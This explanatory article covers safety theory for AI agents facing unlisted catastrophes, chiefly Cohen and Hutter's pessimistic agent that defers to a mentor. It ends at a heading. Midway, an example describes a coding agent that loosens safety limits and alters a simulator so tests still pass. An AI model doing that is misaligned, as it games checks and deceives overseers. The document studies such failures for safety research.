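# Pessimism about unknown unknowns: how an agent can avoid catastrophes that nobody listed in advance

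## Why bad outcomes cannot all be listed, and why an agent cannot find them by trial

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number that scores the result. Designers can keep an agent away from harms they have thought of by forbidding them or attaching a penalty. An *unknown unknown* is a possible bad outcome that the designers have neither named nor described to the agent. Pessimism about unknown unknowns is an approach to building agents that avoid such outcomes anyway, chiefly by having the agent choose actions using a deliberately low estimate of how well they will turn out. The name comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The paper starts from the observation that designers could program an agent to avoid every bad outcome if they could define them all, but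 that they cannot define them all in a sufficiently complex environment.

The problem is most serious for catastrophes, meaning outcomes whose harm nobody can repair. Designers cannot wait for a catastrophe to happen and then correct the agent, as they can with an ordinary failure.

### A household robot

Suppose a robot cleans, cooks and tidies. At each step it gets an observation from its sensors, takes an action (drive forward, open a cupboard, pour from a bottle), and receives a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that its designers built it to accumulate. The robot's *history* is the record of its observations, actions and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that uses the history to determine the next action, or the probability of each possible action.

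The robot also needs hypotheses about which observations and rewards follow from which actions. Each such hypothesis is a *world-model*, and the *model class* is the set of all world-models the robot considers possible. Suppose the robot has two world-models of a stiff cupboard door and gives each a starting probability, or *prior*, of 0.5. A pull opens the door nine times in ten under the "loose" model and three times in ten under the "stuck" model. The robot pulls and the door opens. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the door opening under that model, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for "loose" and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for "stuck", and then rescales them so that they add up to one. The updated probabilities, called the *posterior*, are 75 per cent for "loose" and 25 per cent for "stuck".

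The *value* of a policy under a world-model is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward counts for nine-tenths as much if it arrives one step later. Theorists usually rescale the sum so that value, like reward, lies between 0 and 1:

value = (1 − γ) × expected total of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

A policy that earns 1/2 at every step forever then has a value of 1/2. The same policy can have a high value under one world-model and a value near zero under another. Most proposals for handling unknown unknowns depend on what an agent does when its world-models give a policy such different values.

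### Why a list of forbidden outcomes fails

Thirty yes/no features of the house, such as whether the stove is on, whether a window is open, and whether a child is in the room, give 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion states. A safety inspector who judged one state per second without a break would need 34 years to judge them all.

The inspector has to judge sequences of actions, not only states, because actions that are safe on their own can be harmful in succession. Pouring bleach into a drain is ordinary cleaning, and so is pouring in an ammonia-based cleaner, but doing one shortly after the other produces a toxic gas. If the robot has twenty actions to choose from at each of ten steps, which might cover a minute of its work, there are 20¹⁰ sequences, or about 10¹³. Judging them all at one per second would take the inspector about 324,000 years.

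People shorten the list by writing general rules, such as "cause no fires", instead of listing states one by one. But a machine can follow a rule only if it can compute whether a given history breaks that rule, and a rule about fires doesn't protect against gas.

Designers could instead permit only what they know to be safe. Cohen and Hutter describe the simplest version, in which the agent watches a *mentor* (a trusted human or policy) and takes an action in a given state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. They accept that this may work for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, so it would almost never be allowed to act. And if the environment changes over time, an action that was safe last month may not be safe now.

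### A reward function is also a list

A reward function has the same problem as a list of forbidden outcomes, whether designers write it themselves or train it on people's judgments. It assigns a number to every outcome, but for outcomes nobody thought about, that number is an accident of how the function was written or what data it was trained on.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, work out how much such a function would have to contain to be safe. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome and not the actions that led to it. In their model, the designer's real preferences are a function r\*, which is too complex to write down, so the agent receives a proxy, r̂. The agent knows its environment well and picks the policy that maximises expected proxy reward.

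Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best true value an agent can achieve with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with a randomly initialised, untrained control network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. The second is the best expected true value from an agent that understands its environment very well and optimises a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They expect the second baseline to be much lower than the first, and they call performance catastrophic when its true value falls below a safety threshold set between the two. This definition overlaps with the usual one, but it depends on how low the value falls rather than on whether anyone can undo the harm.

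Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about r\* that r̂ must carry if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent aiming for that outcome would bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value obtained from an arbitrary objective (strictly, above that value plus half its standard deviation), and it grows roughly with the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer has to supply a contingency plan, a sequence of safe outcomes long enough that the agent can probably reach at least one.

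With a threshold of 0.5, an arbitrary-objective level of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not a practical obstacle for a designer. Marklund and colleagues roughly estimate far larger figures for a coding agent. A full description of a single outcome might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Multiplying these figures may give too large a result, because D depends on the bits needed to single out *some* safe outcome, and where safe outcomes are plentiful, that takes far fewer bits than describing one in full.

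The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one kitchen fire is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups that share a reward. They argue that the multiplier stays just as large if the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. This condition is strong, and it is an open question how far the conclusion holds under more natural kinds of generalisation.

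The mechanism is easier to accept than the numbers. In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a utility company rewards a coding agent for keeping power outages few and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could patch the reward function against either trick after discovering it, but cannot guard against every trick in advance. An incompetent agent could not have carried out these tricks. Consistent with this, Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy carrying very little information can still do some good if the designers limit how hard the agent optimises it. Their theorem about information also covers only an objective fixed in advance, and they leave open how much an agent could gain by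 revising its objective as it goes.

### Why learning by trial fails

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has many methods for trying things out and keeping what works. But an agent that uses them to discover dangers its designers could not describe may fall into a *trap*, a state from which good outcomes can no longer be reached. For example, a robot that cannot climb is trapped at the bottom of the stairs if nobody will come to fetch it.

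Much of the theory rules out traps by considering only *ergodic* environments, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Without that assumption, the usual performance guarantees fail. These guarantees limit an agent's *regret*, meaning how much worse it does than a reference policy. Suppose a robot must choose between two identical doors. One leads to a room that gives full reward forever, and the other to a cellar that locks and gives none. The cellar is on the left in some houses and on the right in others. Whatever rule the robot follows, in at least one kind of house it enters the cellar with a probability of at least one half, and its regret then grows with every step. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments.

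A more modest aim is for the agent to do as well as possible from its current position. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. (A weaker version requires only that the gap vanish on average over time.) This standard is so low that the robot at the bottom of the stairs counts as optimal, since no policy would do better from there.

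Even this is too much to ask of a safe agent, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove. Their argument runs through a lemma they name "Try Everything". Suppose that the robot keeps passing the fuse box but sprays it with water only three times in its entire existence. One can define a computable environment that matches the real house exactly until the fourth spraying and pays maximum reward for ever afterwards. Since the robot never sprays a fourth time, its experience would be the same in both. In the imaginary house, though, it would be passing up maximum reward for ever, and so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. An agent with a guarantee for *every* computable environment therefore cannot stop at three sprayings, or at any other number. The proof needs one assumption about the real environment,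 the No Heaven Assumption: no course of action there leads to near-maximal value for ever. (If one did, an agent that had found it could reasonably stop looking.)

The main theorem follows from the lemma. Suppose that a recognisable situation keeps coming back in which some fixed routine would cause a given event, such as the robot's destruction, with a probability of at least 1 per cent. By the lemma, the robot carries out the routine infinitely often. Its chance of surviving a hundred attempts is at most 37 per cent, its chance of surviving a thousand is below one in 20,000, and in the limit the chance is zero. So every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means that such opportunities eventually stop arising. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated, on the grounds that in the real world this entails a huge loss of ability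 in general. The result covers every event, so it holds without anyone having to define destruction.

The theorem concerns an unending lifetime, gives no estimate of how soon the disaster comes, and applies only to agents that have the guarantee. An agent that uses its own probabilities to decide whether exploring is worthwhile may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky one gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming. At the start, trying the risky action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent does better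 to take the safe action.

Cohen and colleagues find this behaviour reasonable, and it is safer than trying everything, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid traps. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether such an agent avoids traps or steers into them depends on its prior. For example, an agent that starts out convinced that the cellar is a treasure room will go in.

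### Unknown to the designer, or missing from the agent's hypotheses

A danger can be unknown in two ways. The robot's designers may never have thought of toxic gas from mixed cleaners, while the robot's model class includes a world-model in which reward collapses after the mixture. The robot can then take the danger into account even though nobody named it. Or none of the robot's world-models may allow for anything of the kind, in which case weighing hypotheses cautiously does not help, because the relevant hypothesis is missing.

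Most proposals deal with dangers the designer has not named. Cohen and Hutter, for instance, assume that the true environment belongs to the agent's model class. This assumption is nearly harmless if the class is enormous, such as all the probabilistic world-models whose predictions a computer can at least approximate from below, but then nobody can compute the posterior in practice. A robot running on real hardware needs a smaller class, which leaves out some possible environments.

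*MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions, to a decision maker who does not know all the states and actions. A first-time video-game player, for example, may think only of the arrow keys and not know that eye movement is also an action. The extended model includes an "explore" action that may reveal unknown actions, but this is still learning by trial, so the agent is exposed to the same traps. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), the agent instead learns of unforeseen factors from an expert's advice, and it reaches an optimal policy in problems with around a million states. Advice removes the need for blind exploration, but it covers only what the expert knows.

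Adding one more hypothesis, "something else", with a probability of 5 per cent helps only if the designer can specify what it predicts. Bayes' rule cannot update its weight unless it gives a probability to each observation, and it cannot affect the robot's choice unless it gives a value to each policy. If the designer sets that value to zero for every policy, all the expected values shrink by the same 5 per cent and their ranking stays the same. If the designer sets it to zero only for the dangerous policies, somebody must already know which those are, which again requires a list. The designer could instead estimate the values from how past surprises turned out in similar decisions. This is sensible where a long record of such decisions exists, but a truly new situation offers little to extrapolate from.

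Some mathematical models of agents assign probabilities to what comes next that add up to less than one. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes interpreting it as ignorance instead, so that the model represents a set of probability distributions. The paper concedes that this interpretation does not by itself justify pessimism. An agent that admits it does not know the probabilities still needs a rule for choosing what to do.

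### Knightian uncertainty and the worst-case rule

Economists have long studied this predicament. They call it Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight: a situation in which there are no agreed probabilities, unlike the roll of a die. The best-known rule for it comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. In place of one probability distribution the decision maker has a set of them, C. The rule scores each option f by its lowest expected utility over the set and picks the option with the highest score:

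J(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

Suppose the robot has to clean a worktop and knows only that the probability that it has a protective seal is between 0.2 and 0.8. Cleaner A has a utility of 1 on a sealed top and 0 on an unsealed one, and cleaner B has the reverse. Plain water has a utility of 0.4 on either. The worst-case expected utility is 0.2 for A and for B, and 0.4 for water, so water is the best of the three by this measure. Choosing between A and B by a coin flip is better still, because its expected utility is 0.5 whatever the probability of a seal.

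Gilboa and Schmeidler call that preference for hedging uncertainty aversion, and it is one of the conditions from which they derive the rule. Another condition, certainty-independence, is new in their work. An earlier version of the paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explains that mixing two options with the same sure thing, in the same proportion, must not change which of them the decision maker prefers. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions and some standard ones behaves as if following the worst-case rule for some set C. The theorem does not specify what a designer should put into the set.

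People can imagine a catastrophe for any action. Crease (2016) makes this complaint about public debate in *Unknown unknowns*, answering a writer who wanted to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, because of dangers nobody could specify. Crease observes that the same argument works equally well against mobile phones or vaccines. He separates established probabilities, which rest on sound principles and observed frequencies, from fictive ones, which people derive from untested assumptions, and he thinks it is foolish to act on the fictive kind.

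The same complaint applies to the worst-case rule. If C contains, for each action, a distribution under which that action ends in disaster, then every action gets the same lowest score, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. This includes doing nothing, since one can just as easily imagine a fire that breaks out because the robot stood still.

Cohen and Hutter avoid this by taking the worst case over only the most probable world-models. They rank the models by posterior probability and keep the top ones until these together hold more than a chosen share of the total. Suppose the share is 95 per cent and the robot gives its three leading models 70, 20 and 6 per cent. Those three total 96 per cent, so the robot ignores the thousands of far-fetched models that split the remaining 4 per cent, including one in which opening the curtains burns the house down.

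This answers the charge that any imagined catastrophe can block any action, but it does not fully answer Crease's complaint. The posterior depends on a prior that somebody chose, and the data may have done little to correct that prior for events that have never occurred, so those probabilities are still fictive by Crease's standard. The share is also a choice, and raising it from 95 to 99.99 per cent brings back many of the far-fetched models, perhaps until no action looks acceptable. In that case Cohen and Hutter's agent hands the decision to its mentor.

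## The pessimistic Bayesian agent: how it chooses actions and when it defers

At every step, Cohen and Hutter's agent updates its posterior, finds the policy with the best worst case, and then either acts on that policy or lets the mentor choose the action. A single number β, between 0 and 1, controls how pessimistic it is.

### Choosing an action

Let M(β) be the set of top-ranked world-models, just large enough for their posterior probabilities to add up to more than β. Write V(π, ν) for the value of policy π under world-model ν, given the history so far. The agent's policy is then

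π(β) = the policy π with the highest value of [ minimum, over all ν in M(β), of V(π, ν) ]

The minimum for the chosen policy is the agent's *pessimistic value*.

Suppose the household robot has to get a stain off a worktop. It can scrub, which it has done many times, or use a solvent it has never tried. In its first world-model, which has a posterior of 0.90, the solvent works quickly and does no harm. In the second (0.07), the solvent dulls the surface. In the third (0.03), the solvent starts a fire, and reward is zero from then on. Scrubbing has a value of 0.6 in all three models, while the solvent has values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.

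| Rule | World-models that count | Scrubbing | Solvent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | all three, weighted | 0.6 | 0.845 | solvent |
| β = 0.8 | first | 0.6 | 0.9 | solvent |
| β = 0.95 | first and second | 0.6 | 0.5 | scrubbing |
| β = 0.98 | all three | 0.6 | 0 | scrubbing |

The solvent has the higher plain average reward despite the possible fire. Rewards cannot go below zero, so a 3 per cent chance of losing everything lowers the average by only 0.027. With β = 0.95 or 0.98 the agent scrubs, because it gives full weight to any world-model in M(β), however small its probability.

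A low β does not make the agent cautious. At β = 0.8, it gives the solvent an even higher value than the plain average, because the first model alone passes the threshold and the agent ignores both bad ones. With β close to zero, the agent plans using only its most probable world-model.

The result also depends on how the designers divide up the hypotheses. Suppose they replace the first model with thirty near-identical versions, each with a posterior of 0.03. The robot's beliefs about the solvent have hardly changed, but the model in which the solvent dulls the surface now ranks first, at 0.07. That model is therefore in M(β) for every β, so the robot scrubs even at β = 0.8.

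The agent repeats the calculation at every step, so it carries out only the first action of each plan. It considers only deterministic policies, on the grounds that some deterministic policy is always optimal. This is true within a single world-model, but choosing by coin flip can have a better worst case across several world-models, as it did with the two worktop cleaners.

Cohen and Hutter adapted their formula from an optimistic agent by Sunehag and Hutter, replacing the maximum over world-models, which encourages exploration, with a minimum that discourages novelty. An older worst-case method, published by Heger in 1994, maximises the worst possible return, but Gaskett later found in experiments that such extreme pessimism does more harm than good. Other methods guard only against errors within some tolerance, but they assume that the agent already knows roughly how every state behaves.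 Cohen and Hutter object that the agent could learn this only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

### When the agent defers

If the robot always scrubs, it never finds out whether the solvent is safe, so the mentor explores instead. Cohen and Hutter assume only that the mentor's policy belongs to a countable set of *mentor-models*, which are the agent's hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. They do not assume that the mentor is skilled. The agent keeps a separate posterior over the mentor-models and updates it only on steps where the mentor has acted.

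To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, each with its posterior probability. It then computes X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model. Let Y be the agent's pessimistic value and Z a positive random number, drawn afresh each time. The agent defers if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

Suppose X is 0.8, Y is 0.6, and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent defers only if Z is below 0.2, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening.

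In the solvent example with β = 0.95, Y is 0.6. Suppose the robot is certain the mentor would use the solvent. With probability 0.90 it draws the first world-model, where the solvent is worth 0.9, and then defers if Z is below 0.3, which has a 15 per cent chance. In the other two models the solvent is worth less than 0.6, so the robot never defers after drawing either of them. The overall chance of deferring is 0.90 × 0.15, or 13.5 per cent. If the mentor then uses the solvent and no fire breaks out, the robot gives the third world-model less weight, without having taken the risk on its own judgment.

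This way of drawing hypotheses from the posterior is called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933. It gives each hypothesis influence in proportion to its probability. The comparison favours the mentor, because the agent scores the mentor by expected value in a plausible world but scores itself by its worst case. Raising β never increases Y, so a more pessimistic agent asks the mentor at least as often as a less pessimistic one with the same beliefs.

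The noise Z can be arbitrarily small, so even a slight apparent advantage for the mentor sometimes leads the agent to defer. Z can also exceed 1, which no difference between values can do, so the agent still acts for itself some of the time. If Z is uniform between 0 and 2, an agent whose pessimistic value Y is above zero acts for itself at least half the time. This holds even when Y is 0.01, meaning that every available policy goes very badly in some plausible world. The agent therefore does not defer in every dangerous situation. Unless Y is exactly zero, its caution lies mostly in the actions it chooses.

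When Y is zero, every policy leads to zero reward forever under at least one world-model in M(β), and the agent always defers. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. A very pessimistic agent is likely to start in this condition, since it has not seen enough to rule out disaster after any action. Cohen explains in a post about the agent that the more pessimistic it is, the more observations it needs before it starts to act.

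To make sure that this stage ends, the designers must never give a reward below some small positive number, while the agent continues to treat zero as possible. Cohen writes that if they broke this rule, the performance results would fail, but the safety results would still hold.

### What one decision costs to compute

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent, but it is far too slow to use outside very simple settings. To estimate value to within 0.01 with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent has to look 44 steps ahead. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possible combinations, so the agent has to assess 8⁴⁴ possible futures, or about 5 × 10³⁹, under every world-model in M(β).

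The algorithm can handle infinitely many world-models without checking them all. It checks them in decreasing order of prior probability and multiplies each prior by the probability that the model assigned to the agent's observations. Since that probability is at most 1, the product for an unchecked model cannot exceed its prior. The algorithm can therefore stop once the models it has checked outweigh any that remain.

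The algorithm also differs slightly from the definition. The definition uses a single world-model, the worst one for the policy, across all future steps. The algorithm picks the worst model again at each step, so it can combine a bad outcome that one model predicts at one step with a bad outcome that another model predicts at the next. Its estimate can therefore be lower than the true pessimistic value but never higher, apart from a small error from looking only 44 steps ahead.

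A practical version would need a way to find bad but plausible world-models with less computation. *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes training an adversary to produce one. The adversary's world-model must fit past observations and rewards nearly as well as the best available model, while assigning the agent the lowest rewards possible. The agent then trains inside this world-model. The allowed gap between the world-model's fit and the best fit has the same role as β.

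Any such version also needs a good measure of what the agent does not know. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) develops a faster form of Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, while the standard method's grows with the cube of that amount. This speeds up one component but does not make the whole agent practical.

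### Why the agent catches up with its mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's true policy is among its mentor-models. They hold for every β between 0 and 1.

The proof begins with a lemma, called Merging of Top Opinions, about the *total variation distance* between models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same future event. One model of the stiff cupboard door gives the next pull a 90 per cent chance of success and the other gives it 30 per cent, so the distance between them is 0.6 for the next pull alone. It approaches 1 over a long run of pulls. According to the lemma, the distance between the truth and the worst predictor in M(β) shrinks to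 zero with probability 1.

The lemma builds on a result from Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009), which Cohen and Hutter call "merge or leave". Either a model's predictions converge to the true probabilities, or its posterior weight goes to zero. If the door is loose, the "stuck" model loses weight quickly. When the odds start even, nine successes in ten pulls bring them to about 2,800 to 1 against that model.

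If the list of models is infinite, belief could keep moving down it to models that the evidence has not yet discredited, so that each model's weight tends to zero even though the weights always add up to 1. Cohen and Hutter prove that this has probability zero if the truth is on the list. The limits of the individual weights add up to 1, so a finite number of models eventually hold more than the share β. M(β) then contains only models that keep some weight, and all of these have come to agree with the truth.

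The agreement covers only the actions the agent takes. Two world-models that differ only about what happens when the robot sprays the fuse box make identical predictions as long as nobody sprays it, so no evidence shifts weight from one to the other. The robot can therefore predict the results of its own behaviour perfectly and still have a plausible model in which spraying ends in disaster. Cohen and Hutter use this lasting ignorance to prove that the agent avoids unprecedented events.

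Ignorance could also leave the robot scrubbing for ever while its mentor does better with the solvent. To show that it does not, Cohen and Hutter suppose that the mentor's policy keeps having a higher value than the agent's by some fixed margin, and derive a contradiction:

1. On each such occasion, the agent defers with a probability that stays above some fixed positive number. Over time it therefore sees the mentor act for one step, for two steps in a row, and for any number k of steps in a row.
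2. The world-models in M(β) become accurate about the plan "do as the mentor would for k steps, then return to my own policy".
3. The agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so this plan cannot be noticeably better than the agent's own policy. The mentor's advantage must come from rewards more than k steps away.
4. Those rewards can add at most γᵏ to the value. With γ = 0.9 that is less than 0.1 after 22 steps and less than 0.01 after 44, so for a large enough k no room is left for the margin.

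It follows that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually stops falling below the mentor's by more than any given margin, however small. The argument works for every pair of world-model and mentor-model that keeps some weight in the posterior, not just the true pair. So in the limit, the sampled value X almost never exceeds Y by a noticeable amount, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The zero condition also stops occurring, because the pessimistic value of the agent's own behaviour approaches its true value, which the minimum reward keeps above zero.

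Even if the probability that the agent asks the mentor approaches zero, the total number of requests may not be finite. For example, an agent that asked with probability 1/t at step t would make about 14 requests on average in its first million steps, but the expected total would grow without limit, so the mentor would have to remain available forever.

The performance result also compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's *current* position, so, like asymptotic optimality, it provides no protection against traps. Cohen and Hutter rely on their separate theorem about unprecedented events for that protection.

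There is also no indication of how long the agent takes to catch up. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred a bound for finite times, but the only ones they knew of for agents in general environments were on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen point out one source of difficulty. If the agent considers every computable environment, its confidence in a claim about the whole future, such as "no reward will ever be negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function. They have since proved a rate of convergence for a simpler agent that can have several mentors.

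### Doing better than the mentor

An imitation learner, which tries to act as the mentor would, would probably also approach the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often. Cohen and Hutter accept this, and base their case for their agent on the prospect that it will do better than some mentors.

The agent provably outperforms its mentor in one small example. It has two actions, heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, so the value of its policy is 3/4. For any β, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half with probability 1.

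This follows from mentor-level performance. Even when the agent plays tails, its value must be at least about 3/4. With γ = 0.9, strict alternation starting with tails is worth only 0.737, because the low reward comes first and is discounted less. The agent must therefore soon play heads more often than tails. The proof guarantees only a small margin, with heads making up at least about 51 per cent of plays in the long run when γ = 0.9. The agent may well do much better, but nobody has proved that it settles on heads every time. It might not, possibly because a run of a thousand heads would be unprecedented, and a world-model in M(β) could predict that it leads to disaster.

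Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approached 1. The example rules this out. An observer who tests whether the actions come from a fair coin or from one slightly biased towards heads will eventually be 99 per cent certain that they don't come from the fair coin. So β controls how cautious the agent is about new events, not how closely it copies its mentor.

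A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme of short research projects, tested a simplified version, advised by Cohen. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's value and chooses by a low quantile of that distribution, a figure that the action's true value probably exceeds. It does this without world-models. In a small grid world with cliffs around the edge, the agent stopped asking for help, outperformed a mentor who moved randomly but safely, and never fell off. This shows that an agent can do all three in practice, although a mentor who moves at random is easy to beat.

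There is only an informal argument that the agent would outperform human mentors. A formal guarantee of anything above mentor level is hard to obtain, because the only stronger guarantee known for general environments is asymptotic optimality, and Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent with that guarantee ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and Hutter therefore start from an agent with no pessimism. They argue that it would be close to optimal and that people do not seem to act optimally, so it should significantly outperform people on most tasks. More pessimistic agents should keep a modest lead unless performance drops sharply at some point as β rises.

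To give a sense of the size of this lead, they ask how often people fail to exploit a pattern that is 99 per cent likely to be real, given what those people have observed. They hesitantly answer "very often", and they expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to exploit such patterns.

The argument is more convincing for a plan that relies on one pattern than for a plan that relies on many. If a plan relies on a hundred independent patterns, each 99 per cent likely to be real, the chance that all of them are real is about 37 per cent. M(β) covers more than 99 per cent of the posterior, so it must include world-models in which at least one of the patterns fails. If a single failure would ruin the plan, the agent will probably reject it, even though a person might try it and succeed. An agent could still gain a lot from simple plans that people overlook.

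In his post about the agent he and Hutter proposed, Cohen writes that greater pessimism would almost certainly make it less likely to exceed human performance, though he has not tried to prove this. He adds that if β were high enough for people to be confident the agent was safe, it might never become much better than a human.

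## What the pessimistic agent is proved to avoid, and at what price

The pessimistic agent's performance is modest, but in return it has a safety guarantee, which Cohen and Hutter call the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. The precedent is that some event has never happened. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause that event.

### The theorem

An *event* E, in this setting, is a set of histories that each end with an action. E happens at step t if the history up to and including the action at step t belongs to the set. For the household robot, E could be "pours an ammonia-based cleaner into a drain that received bleach within the last hour". The theorem gives a minimum for the probability that, over the agent's whole unending life, E never happens for the first time through an action the agent chose itself:

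P(the agent never causes the first E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

- β, as before, sets how pessimistic the agent is.
- μ is the true environment, and w(μ) is the prior probability the agent gives it.
- c_E is a positive number that depends on E. To define it, Cohen and Hutter introduce a second world-model, μ_E, which copies the true environment until E happens and then pays zero reward for ever. c_E is the prior of μ_E divided by the prior of μ.

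The product c_E × w(μ) is therefore the prior of μ_E. As β approaches 1, the fraction goes to 0 and the guaranteed probability goes to 1.

The theorem applies only if μ_E belongs to the agent's model class, which limits how hard E can be to detect. Cohen and Hutter use the class of all world-models that a program can run within set limits on time and memory. A program for μ_E must run μ and check at every step whether E has just happened. If total running time up to step t is limited to f(t), each of the t checks can take about f(t)/t. For example, if f(t) grows as t², the check at step t can take time proportional to t, which is enough to read the whole history once.

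### Why the agent never rules out disaster

Let E be the mixing of the two cleaners. Until somebody mixes them, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so the ratio between their posteriors stays at c_E, and no amount of ordinary cleaning can rule μ_E out. For example, if μ has a prior of 0.01 and μ_E has a prior of 0.0001, evidence that raises μ to 0.6 also raises μ_E to 0.006.

The world-models that the agent leaves out of M(β) together hold less than 1 − β of the posterior, so any single model with more than that must be in M(β). With β at 0.995, the robot has to take μ_E into account once that model's posterior weight reaches 0.006. Under μ_E, a plan that starts with mixing the cleaners earns nothing, so its pessimistic value is zero. The robot therefore does not choose to mix the cleaners. It picks another plan if one has a pessimistic value above zero, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

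A run of misleading observations could still lower the posterior of μ, and μ_E would fall with it, perhaps out of M(β). Cohen and Hutter limit this risk with Doob's martingale inequality. When the data come from μ, the reciprocal of its posterior does not rise on average. If that reciprocal were a share price, nobody could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling after a hundredfold rise, so the chance of such a rise is at most 1 in 100. There is therefore at least a 99 per cent chance that the posterior of μ never falls to a hundredth of its prior.

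This argument doesn't require anyone to describe E. The class contains every world-model within the limits, so it includes a μ_E for mixing cleaners, another for spraying the fuse box, and one for every other event that a program can check in time, whether or not a designer thought of it. To set β, the designers need only a limit on how hard the event is to compute and a suitably low guess at c_E × w(μ), the prior of μ_E.

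The proof also covers many events at once. The protection can fail only if the posterior probability of the truth falls too low, and this source of failure is the same for every event. A β that gives a 99 per cent guarantee for an event with a c_E of 0.001 therefore gives one 99 per cent guarantee that covers all events with a c_E of at least 0.001 together.

### How much pessimism the guarantee needs

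Suppose c_E and w(μ) are both 0.001, so the prior of μ_E is one in a million. To keep the probability of failure to 1 per cent, 1 − β must be at most 0.01 × 0.000001, or 10⁻⁸, so β must be at least 0.99999999. With a β of 0.95, the formula gives a minimum probability of 1 − 50,000, which is negative and so guarantees nothing.

Experience can somewhat reduce the pessimism required. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take the first N actions and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could make w(μ) quite large. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.5, then 1 − β can be as large as 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 500 times the earlier figure. But experience does not change c_E, because the ratio between the weights of μ_E and μ stays fixed until E happens. The posterior of the true model μ also can never reach 1, because the disaster models for events that have not happened yet keep some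 of the probability. If the values of c_E for those models add up to 9, the posterior of μ cannot rise above one tenth.

More complicated events have a smaller c_E. Cohen and Hutter leave the choice of prior open, but a common choice halves a model's prior for every extra bit in its program. If a test for E adds k bits to the program for μ, then c_E is about 2⁻ᵏ. A ten-bit test gives a c_E of about 0.001, and a hundred-bit test gives about 10⁻³⁰. In his post about the agent, Cohen offers "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an event worth covering. A test for this event from the agent's observations might add thousands of bits, unless the program for μ already contained most of the test.

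Prior probabilities add up to 1, so at most a million world-models can have a prior of one in a million or more. In the example with a β of 0.99999999, the 99 per cent guarantee therefore covers at most a million events. Each can be broad, such as "any two cleaning products in the same drain". But whether an event is covered depends on how short a program can describe it, and events with short programs need not be harmful. Ebtekar and Cohen have since proved a bound for a different agent. Their bound still depends on the complexity of the event, but no longer on that of the environment.

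### Two corollaries

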